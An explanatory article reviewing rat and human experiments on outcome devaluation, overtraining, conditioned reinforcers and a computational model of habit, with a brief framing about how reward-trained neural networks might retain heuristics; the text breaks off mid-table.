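# Habits that outlast the value of their outcomes, compared with conditioned reinforcers that fade

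## Two kinds of learned persistence and how each is tested

Instrumental conditioning is a form of learning in which an animal's reward depends on its own behaviour. In the usual laboratory version, a hungry rat in a small chamber can press a lever for a food pellet, though often only some presses deliver one. The press is the *instrumental response* and the pellet is its *outcome*. In Pavlovian conditioning, a stimulus such as a light or a click comes just before food, whatever the animal does.

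Rats that have pressed a lever for food for long enough will sometimes keep pressing after the food has become repulsive to them, even though they would no longer eat it. This learning seems to outlast the value of its reward. A light or click that has regularly come with food can also act as a reward, so that rats will work to produce it, but it loses this effect once food no longer follows it.

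The two findings suggest opposite expectations about artificial neural networks trained by reward. Such a network learns heuristics, tendencies that raised its reward across many training situations. If the reward then changes, the heuristics might stay, like the rat's pressing, or fade, like the click's appeal. But experimenters used quite different procedures on the animals to obtain the two findings, and that difference matters when choosing between the comparisons.

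### Two things a rat could learn about a lever

The rat may learn a *stimulus-response association*, a direct link from the situation (the chamber, the lever, perhaps a tone) to the act of pressing. Food strengthens this link but is not part of it. This is the psychologist Edward Thorndike's "law of effect". Alternatively, the rat may learn a *response-outcome association*, in which it learns that pressing produces this particular food and presses because it wants the food. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe this second kind of behaviour as an interaction between a belief that the action causes the outcome and a desire for the outcome.

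A hungry rat that likes the pellets will press the lever whether pressing is a goal-directed action or a habit, so observation alone can't distinguish the two. To tell them apart, the experimenter must remove the rat's desire for the pellets without changing its belief that pressing produces them. *Outcome devaluation* is designed to do this. A *goal-directed action* is a response that decreases when its outcome loses value, while a *habit* is one that doesn't decrease after the same treatment when tested without food.

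### The devaluation experiment, step by step

Perez and Dickinson's model case is an experiment that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain, while pellets of the other kind arrived free. The experimenters then removed the lever, let the rats eat one kind of pellet and made them ill, repeating this until the rats refused that pellet when it was freely available. Finally, they put the lever back and counted presses without delivering any pellets. Rats with an aversion to the pellet they had worked for pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free one.

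The rats never got a nasty pellet for pressing the lever. A rat that presses less must therefore be combining two things it learned on separate occasions: that this lever gives these pellets and that these pellets are now bad. A simple stimulus-response link can't produce that result, because it contains no record of the pellet. Rats with much longer training often don't press less, and this finding gave habits their reputation for persistence.

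Researchers usually induce the illness by injecting lithium chloride, a salt that causes nausea. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, for example, rats spent three daily sessions in the chamber receiving 40 free deliveries of the reward they had earlier pressed for, and were injected immediately after each session. The ten-minute lever test took place 24 hours after the last session.

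Repeated illness could reduce a rat's pressing for reasons unrelated to the pellet, such as making the rat less active or making it dislike the chamber. The standard design, described by Bouton (2021) in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, controls for this with a second group that gets the same pellets and the same lithium chloride, but on separate days. These "unpaired" rats get just as sick as the "paired" rats but have no reason to associate the pellets with illness. The response is goal-directed if the paired group presses less than the unpaired group, and a habit if both groups press at the same rate.

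Other controls serve a similar purpose but have different weaknesses. Adams and Dickinson gave every rat an aversion to one of its two foods and varied only whether that was the food the rat had earned by pressing. The amphetamine experiment compared lithium chloride with harmless saline, so one group had been more ill than the other. That difference would tend to make pressing look goal-directed when it isn't, so it matters less when the finding is that pressing persisted.

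**Withholding food during the test.** Suppose the lever did deliver pellets in the test. A rat pressing purely from habit would press, find a pellet that disgusts it, and learn on the spot to press less. The experimenter would see a drop and wrongly conclude that the rat had been thinking of the food all along. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* gives this as the reason for the procedure: presenting the reinforcer would allow new learning. (The same survey notes that many studies found no habit even after extensive training.)

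*Extinction* is a phase in which reward no longer follows the response or the stimulus, so the test for a habit is a short period of extinction. Unrewarded pressing tends to decline both in rats with the aversion and in rats without it. "The habit persisted" means only that the two groups pressed about as much as each other over ten minutes or so, not that the rats with the aversion would have pressed for weeks.

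The evidence for a habit is that rats given an aversion to the food press as much as rats that were not. A weak aversion would produce the same result, so experimenters need to check that the rats no longer want the food. Adams and Dickinson relied on the rats' refusal to eat it. In the amphetamine experiment, the check came a day after the test without food, when pressing earned the reward again for fifteen minutes. If the aversion has taken hold, rats should not keep pressing when pressing delivers the food.

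Experimenters working with people commonly devalue a snack by having participants eat it until they are sick of it, then test whether they still press a key to earn more. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, point out that a participant may be full and still want the snack for later, or may press because there is nothing else to do. They replaced the food with money, so that the devalued outcome meant a financial loss, and ran the task with 107 students. Most of the students responded in a goal-directed way, and habit-like responding was far less common than in the earlier food studies. It was more common in students for whom the devaluation had worked less well. The researchers found the same relationship when they reanalysed data from two of those food studies, although they hadn't registered that analysis in advance. A drop in a group's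 average liking for a food is therefore not good enough evidence that every member has stopped wanting it.

Researchers also commonly devalue a food for rodents by feeding it to them before the test, without making them ill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the mice had 45 minutes of access to a flavoured liquid food before each test. On one day it was the flavour they had earned by pressing, and on another day it was a different flavour, so each mouse served as its own control. A full stomach affects both days equally, so only a loss of appetite for the particular flavour could make the results differ. The experimenters found no difference in how much the mice drank between the two conditions.

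Feeding an animal to devalue its food can make goal-directed pressing look like a habit. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes an experiment in which Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press for food and later tested some of them when they were full. When presses produced no food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones, as they would if pressing were a habit. But once presses produced food again, the full rats stopped pressing after a few trials. Rigoli's explanation is that these rats had only ever eaten this food when hungry and had not yet learned that it was worth less to them when full, so they could still have been pressing to get it. The animal therefore needs to taste the outcome in its devalued state before the test, a step that *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) includes in its account of the procedure.

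Smith and Graybiel mention a second criterion that some researchers add. A habit should be insensitive to changes in the contingency between action and outcome (how consistently the action leads to the reward), as well as to changes in the reward's value. According to Bouton, devaluation is still the main way of identifying a habit.

### Measuring the power of a stimulus

A *conditioned reinforcer* is a stimulus that strengthens responses because it has been paired with reward. The simplest test is whether it can maintain a response the animal has already learned. *Elements of a compound elicit little conditioned reinforcement* (Gonzalez, 2021) cites a 1938 experiment by Bugelski as an early example of research on how parts of an outcome maintain behaviour. Bugelski trained rats to press for a food pellet and a click delivered together.

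An old response is a poor measure on its own because the rat already has other reasons to make it. A stricter test uses a response that has never earned food. Fernando, Murray and Milton (2013), in *The amygdala*, describe the usual version. A tone precedes food for a number of trials, with no lever present. The animal then gets two levers, one that turns on the tone and one that does nothing. Neither delivers food. If the animal learns to prefer the lever that turns on the tone, the tone has become a reward in its own right. Presses on the inactive lever indicate how much of the pressing is restlessness. In a cocaine experiment, *Activation of Exchange Protein Activated by cAMP in the Rat Basolateral Amygdala*, the test ran for an hour and used nose-pokes instead of lever presses. Each successful nose-poke produced ten seconds of a light and tone that had previously accompanied the drug.

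Experimenters measure the loss of this power by repeatedly presenting the stimulus without the reward and watching how much the animals will still do for the stimulus. Rigoli summarizes the older literature as showing that a conditioned reinforcer gradually stops motivating choice under this treatment. The new-response test also weakens the reinforcer while measuring it, because each time the rat turns on the tone, it hears the tone without getting food.

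### Devaluation and omission are different operations

Devaluation makes the rat stop wanting the pellets, although as far as it can know, the lever still delivers them. With omission, the pellets are as attractive as ever but no longer arrive. The two well-known findings therefore differ in both the procedure and what is tested, since a habit is a response that persists after devaluation and a conditioned reinforcer is a stimulus whose reinforcing effect fades after omission.

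| What the animal learned about | Devaluation: it no longer wants the reward | Omission: the reward stops coming |
|---|---|---|
| A response, such as a lever press | Falls after moderate training; often persists after long training | Declines, even when it is a habit |
| A stimulus, such as a light or click | Can still strengthen a new response, though other measures give mixed results | Gradually stops strengthening responses |

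Responses and stimuli can be compared fairly only within a column of the table, so we learn little about responses and stimuli themselves by comparing the top left cell with the bottom right.

Habits, like conditioned reinforcers, fade when the reward stops coming. Bouton reports experiments in which he and Steinfeld gave rats either a little lever training or enough to make pressing a habit, then let them press without reward in a different chamber. Pressing fell to roughly zero in both cases. The change of chamber complicates this result a little, because in Bouton's experiments habits tend to turn back into goal-directed actions in a new place. To find out whether habits fade more slowly than conditioned reinforcers, one would have to measure both under the same omission of reward.

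The key devaluation experiment is by Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*. As Rigoli describes it, they paired a stimulus with sugar water, then paired the sugar water with lithium chloride, and then gave the rats a lever that produced the stimulus alone. The rats still pressed for it. Rigoli concludes that the stimulus had become valuable in itself, not just as a route to the sugar. If that is right, a conditioned reinforcer can survive devaluation much as a habit does, and most of the apparent contrast between lasting habits and fading reinforcers reflects the difference between devaluation and omission.

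This cell of the table is the least certain of the four, however. In work by Robert Rescorla that Rigoli also reviews, animals stopped showing their conditioned reaction to a food signal after the food lost its value. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, found both persistence and decline in one procedure. After sucrose had made their rats ill, the rats' approaches to the lever that signalled it if anything increased, while approaches to the place where it arrived did not persist in the same way. Rigoli thinks animals treat such a stimulus partly as a sign of food and partly as a good thing in itself, so the result depends on which of these the test measures. Nobody seems to have tested whether longer training makes a conditioned reinforcer more resistant to devaluation, as it can for a lever press.

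### The prediction-error rule

Much of the theory in this field starts from one small equation, which Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 for Pavlovian conditioning:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward received − old estimate)

The estimate is how much reward the animal expects. The part in brackets is the *prediction error*, the difference between the reward the animal received and the reward it expected. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far one experience moves the estimate.

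Suppose a pellet has a value of 1, the learning rate is 0.2, and after long training the click's estimated value is 1. If the click then sounds and no pellet comes, the new estimate is 1 + 0.2 × (0 − 1) = 0.8. A second click without a pellet would lower it to 0.64, and further trials like this would bring it closer to zero.

If the experimenter instead devalues the pellet in a session with no clicks, the click's estimated value stays at 1, even though the pellet is now disgusting. The animal hasn't heard the click, so there is no error to change the estimate. Theorists call this kind of estimate a *cached value*, a running record of past reward that doesn't include which outcome supplied it. The arithmetic would be the same for a lever press, so any cached value, whether of a stimulus or a response, should stay the same after devaluation and then shrink under omission.

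The equation is too simple in at least one way that matters for persistence, because taken literally it implies that omission erases the old learning. Fernando and colleagues instead define extinction as new learning that inhibits the original memory in a particular context, and Bouton's rats resumed pressing when he returned them to the chamber where they had first learned to press.

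## What happens when an overtrained rat's food is devalued

After moderate training, rats press less for a food that has made them ill. The usual account is that after *overtraining*, which means training that continues well beyond the point where they have learned the response, they press about as much as rats with no aversion to the food. Any argument that a network's heuristics will last because habits last depends on this finding. The effect is real but inconsistent, since many overtrained rats have stayed goal-directed, and so have most of the people whom experimenters have tried to overtrain.

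### The founding experiments

In his first attempt, reported in 1980, Adams found that making a pellet repulsive had no effect on how much rats later pressed for it in extinction. Taken alone, this result was consistent with Thorndike's law of effect and gave no sign that rats keep the food in mind. A year later, in the experiment with earned and free pellets, Adams and Dickinson found that rats did press less for a food they had come to dislike.

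Adams's next experiment, in 1982, offered a way to reconcile the two results. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011) describe its design in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*. One group of rats made 100 rewarded presses and another made 500. Adams then devalued the pellets for some rats in each group and tested all the rats without food. Devaluation reduced pressing in the 100-press group but not in the 500-press group.

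In 1985 Dickinson drew this work together in a paper on "behavioural autonomy", his term for a response's independence from the current value of its outcome. He attributed this to more than repetition. A new rat presses at an uneven rate and gets more food when it presses more, but a practised rat presses and collects food steadily, so it has little chance to notice that food depends on pressing. Bouton describes this as the dominant idea in the learning theory of habits, though he knows of surprisingly few experiments that test whether it explains habits formed through long practice.

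The 500-press result has another difficulty, because a rat that makes 400 extra rewarded presses also eats 400 extra pellets while hungry. Dickinson's laboratory later separated the two, using a change in hunger instead of illness. They trained hungry rats to press for pellets, let some of them eat the pellets when they were not hungry, and then tested their pressing in extinction. Among rats with less training, those that had eaten the pellets when full pressed less when tested full. Overtrained rats with the same experience pressed just as much, so their pressing appeared habitual.

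A second experiment traced this resistance to the extra pellets the overtrained rats had eaten while hungry, not to their longer experience of the lever producing pellets. In the last experiment, overtrained rats were given more of the pellets when they weren't hungry, and this time they did press less when full. They had apparently been pressing for the food all along. They had eaten it hundreds of times while hungry, and a brief experience of eating it when full wasn't enough to change how much they valued it.

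This doesn't explain away Adams's result with rats trained for 500 presses, because illness makes a pellet disgusting in a way that a full stomach doesn't. But it does mean that overtrained rats resist devaluation partly because the value they place on the food is harder to change, which has nothing to do with the lever.

### Rats with a choice of foods

Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla posed the first serious challenge. In 1985 and 1988 they trained rats extensively on two or more responses, each earning a different food. Klossek and colleagues report that the rats remained sensitive to the value of each food. In 1988 Colwill and Rescorla concluded that the association between response and outcome played a growing role as training went on, the opposite of what one would expect if training gradually turned responses into habits.

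The rats didn't completely stop working for the devalued food, and some researchers read the remaining responses as a habit. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* gives two less interesting explanations. The rats could have been checking whether the response still brought them nothing they wanted, or their aversion to the food could have been incomplete. Taste-aversion training can leave some of the food's value intact because the animal must eat the food to associate it with illness, and it may start refusing the food before that value is gone.

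Adams had already suggested that a rat remembers the pellet's taste and smell early in training, but later remembers only that something good arrives. Illness makes the rat averse to the pellet's taste, which would not affect a rat that was pressing for "something good". Peter Holland made a similar proposal in 2004, and added that a rat earning two different foods has a reason to keep remembering which is which. This could explain why a choice of foods protects rats from habit. When he trained rats on two responses that both earned the same food, they lost their sensitivity to its value after extended training, so having two responses was not enough to protect them.

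In 2010 Kosaki and Dickinson tested whether contact with two foods was enough to keep rats goal-directed. All their rats had extensive training and received about the same number of each kind of food. Some rats earned both foods by pressing different levers, while others earned one by pressing and got the other free. Only the rats that earned both foods pressed less for the devalued one, so regular contact with two flavours had not kept the others goal-directed. Klossek and colleagues pointed out, however, that rats may pay less attention to the flavour of food that arrives whatever they do. If so, the second group never had the same experience of two foods.

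They tried to close the gap by testing 42 children aged three and four, who touched pictures of butterflies on a screen to play short cartoon clips. A red butterfly played clips from one cartoon and a green butterfly played clips from another. Half the children always saw both butterflies and could choose between them, while the other half saw only one at a time. Each group earned about ten clips from each cartoon, so both groups had two outcomes that depended on their own actions. The researchers then made one cartoon boring by showing its three clips five times, and gave the children a minute with both butterflies, during which touching them played no clips. The children who had been able to choose preferred the butterfly for the cartoon that hadn't been repeated, but the other children showed no such preference.

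If that result is right, choosing is what matters. But twenty clips in about six minutes is far too little training to count as overtraining, so it would be odd to call the second group's touches a deeply ingrained habit. These children had also never seen the two butterflies side by side before the test. They may have known which cartoon each one played but had no practice using that knowledge to choose.

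Long training may affect stimuli and responses differently. In *Amount of training effects in representation-mediated food aversion learning*, Holland (2005) gave rats either a little or a lot of training with a signal for food. When he paired the signal with a toxin, the rats developed an aversion to the absent food, but only if they had had little training. When he paired the food with the toxin, the rats reacted less to the signal, even after extended training. Long training had evidently changed what the signal brought to mind, but the rats could still use it to adjust to the food's new value. Holland measured the rats' reactions to the signal, not their willingness to work for it, so the result doesn't settle how overtraining affects a conditioned reinforcer. It does suggest that increasing training from 100 to 500 presses has no simple equivalent in training with a signal.

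### One lever and a great deal of training

Choice can't be the whole explanation, because rats with only one lever can also stay goal-directed for a very long time. In a 2018 study led by Eric Thrailkill, Bouton and his colleagues trained rats to press a lever during a 30-second tone. The first press after a random interval, averaging 30 seconds, earned a pellet, but only during the tone. Different groups had 4, 22 or 66 sessions before the experimenters gave some rats in each group an aversion to the pellets. In every group, the rats with the aversion pressed less than those without it.

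The rats with 66 sessions had experienced about 1,054 pairings of a press with a pellet. Bouton's laboratory had produced habits with about 360 pairings in the more common *free-operant* procedure, where the lever is available throughout a long session and no signal marks when to press. After almost three times as many pairings, the rats with 66 sessions still pressed less when the pellets were devalued, so by this measure their pressing had not become a habit.

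When the tone lasted eight minutes, however, extended training did produce a habit. The experimenters then realised that the longer tone had also made food more certain, because a rat always earned something during eight minutes but earned a pellet in only about half of the 30-second tones. They went back to 30-second tones and varied only the proportion of tones in which a rat could earn a pellet, keeping the total number of rewards equal. Rats that could earn a pellet in every tone developed a habit, while rats that could earn one in half the tones remained goal-directed.

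In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, Smeets, Minnaard and colleagues (2022) trained rats to press a lever for small amounts of alcohol, a reward for which one might expect habits to form easily. The number of presses required varied unpredictably from one to six. The researchers tested the rats twice after 50 sessions and twice after at least 100. At each stage, the rats could drink alcohol for 45 minutes before one test and had a weak sugar solution before the other. Among the 47 rats, drinking alcohol sharply reduced pressing at both stages, with no significant difference between the stages. Intoxication itself might have reduced pressing, so after the 50-session stage the researchers repeated the test with alcohol at half the strength and got a similar result.

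Some rats became less sensitive to devaluation between the two stages and others became more sensitive, so the average doesn't show how much the rats varied. With only one pair of tests at each stage, though, it is hard to tell a developing habit from an unusual day. Other laboratories have reported that long training reduces sensitivity when rats work for alcohol, cocaine or nicotine, so experimenters disagree about drugs too.

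In *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum*, rats learned to perform a sequence of actions. Twelve of them went from one training session a day to two for ten days, but their sequences still didn't become habitual. The experimenters then trained some of the rats with punishment for incorrect sequences instead.

The oddest pattern comes from Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*. They tested rats after 2, 8, 16 or 31 daily sessions on a lever that delivered a pellet about once a minute. An hour of free access to the pellets before the test reduced pressing only in the rats trained for 16 sessions. Those trained for 31 sessions seemed to press out of habit, as the standard account would predict, but so did those trained for only two, which had hardly had time to form a habit.

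Part of this may be specific to the animals. Iguchi and his co-authors used albino rats, which they think learn slowly, and they acknowledge that other experimenters have found sensitivity very early in training. For instance, mice with limited training were sensitive in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*. The late-stage evidence is also weaker than it looks. The researchers tested the same ten rats that had been sensitive at 16 sessions and inferred a habit because the difference between the two conditions was no longer statistically significant, but ten rats is a small sample for showing that a difference has disappeared.

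### Attempts to overtrain people

The best-known human demonstration is an experiment that Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues published in 2009. The 31 participants learned to press keys for two snacks when they saw particular patterns on a screen. One group trained for one day and the other for three. Each participant then ate one of the snacks until it lost its appeal, and could again press for both. The three-day group kept pressing for the unwanted snack more than the one-day group did.

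Nine years later, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that five attempts to produce the same effect of training had all failed. Two attempts closely repeated Tricomi's task. Another used a computer task in which people try not to respond for rewards that have become worthless. In the other two, people pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks or responded to avoid loud noises. Small experiments that find an effect tend to exaggerate its size, so the researchers recruited at least 24 people per group, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect about half as large as Tricomi's.

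I'd give the two repetitions — that is, the experiments closest to the original — the most weight.

The shock experiment was a weaker test of the idea. Its "extended" group had 99 training trials in a single session, while the "brief" group had six. The experimenters told everyone which wrist was now safe and that their only remaining task was to protect the other. People who have just heard this are unlikely to fall back on a habit less than an hour old.

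Later work has not confirmed the effect, and Smeets and colleagues cite several further reports of no habit in people after prolonged training. Incomplete devaluation, the possibility Vázquez-Millán and colleagues raised, can't easily explain Tricomi's result, since both of her groups went through the same eating procedure. But with about 15 people in each group, a few who were still hungry could have made a difference.

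### Four proposed conditions for a habit

Researchers have proposed at least four conditions that turn a goal-directed action into a habit: the amount of training, a weak correlation between the rate of responding and the rate of reward, having only one response to make, and predictable reward. In the table, "fits" means we would expect the result from that condition, and "against" means we would expect a different result.

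| Result | Amount of training | Weak rate correlation | Single response | Predictable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit after 500 rewarded presses but not after 100 | Fits | Fits, if pressing became steadier | No test | Fits |
| No habit after long training on two responses for different foods | Against | Fits | Fits | No test |
| No habit after about 1,054 rewards, with half the tones unrewarded | Against | Fits | Against | Fits |
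| Habit when every tone brings reward, but not when half do | No test | Against | No test | Fits |
| Habit within six sessions when a lever appears for each trial and five presses earn sugar water | Against | Against | Fits | Fits |
| No habit after 100 or more sessions of pressing for alcohol | Against | Fits | Against | Against |

The simplest theory of habit formation is that each rewarded press strengthens the link between situation and response until that link controls the behavior. The results after 360 and 1,054 pairings in Bouton's laboratory show that no single number of rewards produces this change. But more training can still produce a habit within one procedure. When Bouton's group rewarded the fifth press after a tone came on, the rats were goal-directed after moderate training and habitual after more.

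**Rate correlation.** Dickinson's theory is easiest to see by comparing two schedules. On a *ratio schedule*, food depends on the number of presses. If one press in 20 pays on average, a rat that goes from 20 to 40 presses a minute doubles its income from one pellet a minute to two. On an *interval schedule*, food becomes available after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. If the average wait is *T* and the rat presses at rate *B*, its income is roughly

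pellets per unit of time = 1 / (*T* + 1/*B*)

With a wait of one minute, 20 presses a minute earn about 0.95 pellets and 40 presses earn about 0.98. Doubling the press rate adds only about 0.03 pellets a minute, so the rat experiences little connection between pressing and food. Dickinson and his colleagues found in 1983 that habits form more readily on interval schedules, as this theory predicts. The theory also explains why choice protects against habit, because a rat pressing one lever regularly experiences what happens when it leaves the other alone.

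*Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (Vandaele, Pribut and Janak, 2017) is harder to reconcile with the idea that a strong correlation between responding and reward keeps behavior goal-directed. In its procedure, a lever slid into the chamber, five presses earned a reward, and the lever slid out again. This is a ratio schedule, so pressing and reward were perfectly correlated. Yet rats working for sugar water became insensitive to devaluation within six sessions, after at most 390 earned rewards. Rats on the same five-press schedule were goal-directed when the lever stayed in the chamber throughout. The arrival of the lever seems to have mattered more than the correlation.

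The results in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* are a further problem for the simple theory. Rats worked on two levers in turn for different foods. After extensive training, they were still sensitive to the food's value if it had been available every 90 seconds on average, but not if it had been available every 15 seconds. By the formula above, going from 20 to 40 presses a minute raises income by about 9 percent on the richer schedule and by less than 2 percent on the leaner one, so the simple theory predicts that the leaner schedule should produce the habit. The rats on the richer schedule also received more food in total, so the researchers equalised the number of rewards in a second experiment.

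**A single response.** The experiments on choice support this condition, but the rats with 1,054 rewards and the rats working for alcohol show that a single response isn't sufficient for a habit. Using two foods doesn't always prevent a habit either. Vandaele and her co-authors point to earlier experiments in which overtrained rats developed habits even though each of two responses had its own outcome. The rats in those experiments were trained to follow signals for which response to make, so they had less choice than the number of levers might suggest.

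**Predictable reward.** Bouton thinks animals stop attending to what they're doing once the reward is no longer in doubt. He takes the idea from a theory of attention by John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall, which uses the prediction error in a new way. In its simplest form, the attention an animal pays to a signal on one trial equals the size of the error on the trial before:

attention = | reward received − reward expected |

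If a tone always brings a pellet worth 1, the animal comes to expect 1, so the error shrinks to 0 and attention to the tone declines too. If the tone brings a pellet half the time, the animal expects about 0.5 and is wrong by about 0.5 on every trial, however long training lasts. Bouton extends this account of attention from the signal to the response.

This condition has the best record in the table. The cleanest experiment compared tones during which reward was always available with tones during which it was available half the time, and both groups earned the same number of rewards. The condition still has exceptions. When Bouton's group used the arrival of a lever instead of a tone, rats formed habits whether reward was certain or not. Rats working for alcohol could always earn a drink by pressing a few more times, yet as a group they did not form habits.

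Vandaele and colleagues cite work that takes the opposite view, attributing habits on interval schedules to uncertainty and to the longer gap between most presses and the food. The two views may concern different kinds of uncertainty. On an interval schedule, a rat can't tell which press will produce food, but it can be confident that food will come before long. Bouton's theory concerns uncertainty about whether any food will follow the signal.

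### A strong habit or a poor memory of the outcome

All these experiments infer a habit from something that fails to happen: devaluation doesn't reduce pressing. A rough formula, meant only as an illustration, makes the weakness of that inference clear. Let *w* be the share of control that belongs to habit, *k* how well the animal remembers which food the response earns, and *d* how much of its value the food has lost, each between 0 and 1. Then

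proportional fall in pressing = (1 − *w*) × *k* × *d*

Three rats could each press 10 percent less after the devaluation procedure for different reasons. The first rat's pressing is 90 percent habit. The second has no habit, but has almost forgotten which food the lever gives and presses because something good usually comes. The third has no habit and remembers the food well, but still likes it. The test can't distinguish them. Checking whether the animal refuses the food would identify the third rat, but wouldn't separate the second from the first.

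People with obsessive-compulsive disorder tend to keep responding for devalued outcomes. This could be because their habits are unusually strong or because they are worse at using what they know about consequences. De Wit and colleagues favour the second explanation, because if extra training doesn't make healthy people less sensitive to devaluation in these tasks, it's doubtful that the tasks measure habit strength at all.

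Small samples make the problem worse. In *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism*, 20 ordinary mice showed no significant fall in pressing after devaluation (*p* = 0.17), which the researchers took as consistent with habit. Fifteen BTBR mice did show a significant fall (*p* = 0.032), which they took as a sign of goal-directed control. But a *p*-value of 0.17 is weak evidence of a fall, not evidence that there was none. When the researchers divided the animals by sex, ordinary females and BTBR males had the same *p*-value, 0.25.

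The devaluation method can also change the conclusion. Vandaele and colleagues found that rats working for grain pellets pressed less after eating their fill of them, which would make the pressing goal-directed. But neither an aversion to the pellets nor a change in training that made free pellets available between trials affected pressing, and both results suggest a habit. The researchers could not explain why the results differed.

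Overtraining avoids the ambiguity only if practice strengthens a habit without making the animal forget what it is working for, and two of the main explanations of overtraining conflict with this. Adams and Holland proposed that long training reduces the rat's memory of the food to "something good". In Dickinson's theory, steady pressing deprives the rat of the experience it needs to maintain its knowledge that pressing produces food. On either account, an overtrained rat keeps pressing at least partly because it has lost knowledge that would have led it to stop.

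In the experiment by Iguchi and colleagues, the least-trained rats were insensitive to devaluation without having formed a habit. After the devaluation test, the experimenters gave every rat a choice between its usual lever and one that had never produced a reward. Rats with 31 sessions of training pressed the usual lever almost exclusively, often in bursts, while rats with only two sessions showed no significant preference. Devaluing the pellets had not affected the two-session rats either, most likely because they had not yet learned that pressing the lever produced food.

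## The view that a habit is a response with no stored value

According to the oldest explanation, a habit is only a tendency to repeat what the animal has usually done in the same situation. It stores no value, whether current or out of date. An overtrained rat may remember the food pellets well and find them disgusting, but neither fact affects the link between the lever and pressing it.

### Strengthening by reward and by repetition

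Thorndike's law of effect is one version of this view, since reward strengthens the bond between situation and response without becoming part of it. Under his law of exercise, practice strengthens the bond whether or not reward follows. The psychologist Elliot Ludvig contrasts the two laws in The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019). *Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) describes a computational model of strengthening by repetition, in which recent actions become stronger simply because the animal has taken them.

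The two laws make different predictions when most presses earn nothing. A rat on an interval schedule might press 20 times in a minute and earn one pellet. Under the law of effect, only the press that earned the pellet builds the habit, while under the law of exercise all 20 do.

Most earlier models took the rival view that a habit is a running estimate of past reward. Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, finds this close to a contradiction, since experimenters define habits by their insensitivity to reward. But that argument doesn't show that repetition, rather than reward, builds habits. A bond built by reward could also be unaffected by later changes in the reward, as in Thorndike's account.

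A better argument comes from *contingency degradation*, in which the experimenter breaks the link between pressing and food, for instance by making a press delay the next pellet. An animal that stored a value for each action should learn that doing nothing now brings more food, but habits often persist. Collingwood credits this objection to Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine.

Evidence from the brain also supports this view. Inactivating particular regions can make an animal's behaviour more habitual or more goal-directed, so habits and goal-directed action seem to depend on separate circuits. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that the circuits carrying running estimates of reward overlap mostly with those for goal-directed action. They conclude that such estimates belong to the goal-directed system and that habits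 need no estimate of reward.

### The three parts of the model

The model has two controllers, which learn separately, and an arbiter, which combines them.

| Part | What it takes in | What it puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Habit controller | The situation and the action the animal just took | A habit strength for each action |
| Goal-directed controller | The action, the reward that followed and what each reward is now worth | An expected value for each action |
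| Arbiter | The habit strengths and the expected values | A weight for each controller, and from these the probability of each action |

**Habit controller.** After every trial, the habit strength of each action changes by this rule:

new strength = old strength + habit learning rate × (action taken − old strength)

"Action taken" is 1 for the action the animal performed and 0 for every other action. The rule has the same form as the prediction-error rule for reward, with the action in place of the reward. Collingwood calls the part in brackets an *action prediction error*. This error is large when the animal does something unusual for the situation and close to zero when it does the usual thing.

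With training, a habit's strength moves toward the proportion of occasions on which the animal takes the action. A rat that presses a lever on every trial approaches a strength of 1, while one that presses on half of them stays near 0.5 however long training lasts.

The goal-directed controller learns from reward. In Collingwood's simplified version, it updates the expected value of each action by the prediction-error rule for reward, with its own learning rate. The original model keeps a separate estimate for each kind of reward and multiplies it by what that reward is currently worth. This detail is essential for devaluation because a single running total couldn't change without another press. If a press yields one sugar pellet and sugar becomes worthless, the value of pressing in the original model drops to zero at once.

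**Arbiter.** The arbiter computes two quantities. One, *g*, measures how much the expected values of the available actions differ, counting each action in proportion to how often the animal takes it. The other, *h*, measures how much the habit strengths differ. The weight on the habit controller is then

*w* = 1 / (1 + exp(*a* × *g* − *b* × *h* − *c*))

where *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. The weight lies between 0 and 1. It falls when it matters a great deal which action the animal takes, and rises when one action has become much more habitual than the others. The drive toward each action is

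drive = *w* × habit strength + (1 − *w*) × expected value

The full model also multiplies each term by a scaling constant. A standard formula, softmax, then turns the drives into probabilities, so the action with the largest drive is the most likely to be chosen but is not certain to be.

The behaviour of *g* is easiest to see with two actions. Suppose pressing is worth 1, doing something else is worth 0, and the rat presses with probability *p*. Then

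*g* = √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

At *p* = 0.5 this gives 0.5, and at *p* = 0.99 it gives about 0.1. Pressing is worth the same in both cases, but a rat that nearly always presses rarely tries the alternative. This is close to Dickinson's idea that a practised rat has little chance to notice that food depends on pressing.

### An illustration with 100 and 500 presses

Take a habit learning rate of 0.01, chosen only for illustration, and a rat that starts with no habit and presses on every trial. Its habit strength after *n* presses is

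strength = 1 − 0.99^*n*

Habit strength is about 0.63 after 100 presses and 0.99 after 500, the numbers of rewarded presses in Adams's 1982 experiment. Making the pellets repulsive does not change this strength, because the habit rule has no term for reward.

Suppose the arbiter gives the habit controller a weight of 0.3 after 100 presses and 0.9 after 500. Assume also that both scaling constants are 1 and that the weights stay fixed during a short test. The results below show how behaviour changes if devaluation takes the value of pressing from 1 to 0.

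| | Drive before devaluation | Drive after devaluation | Fall |
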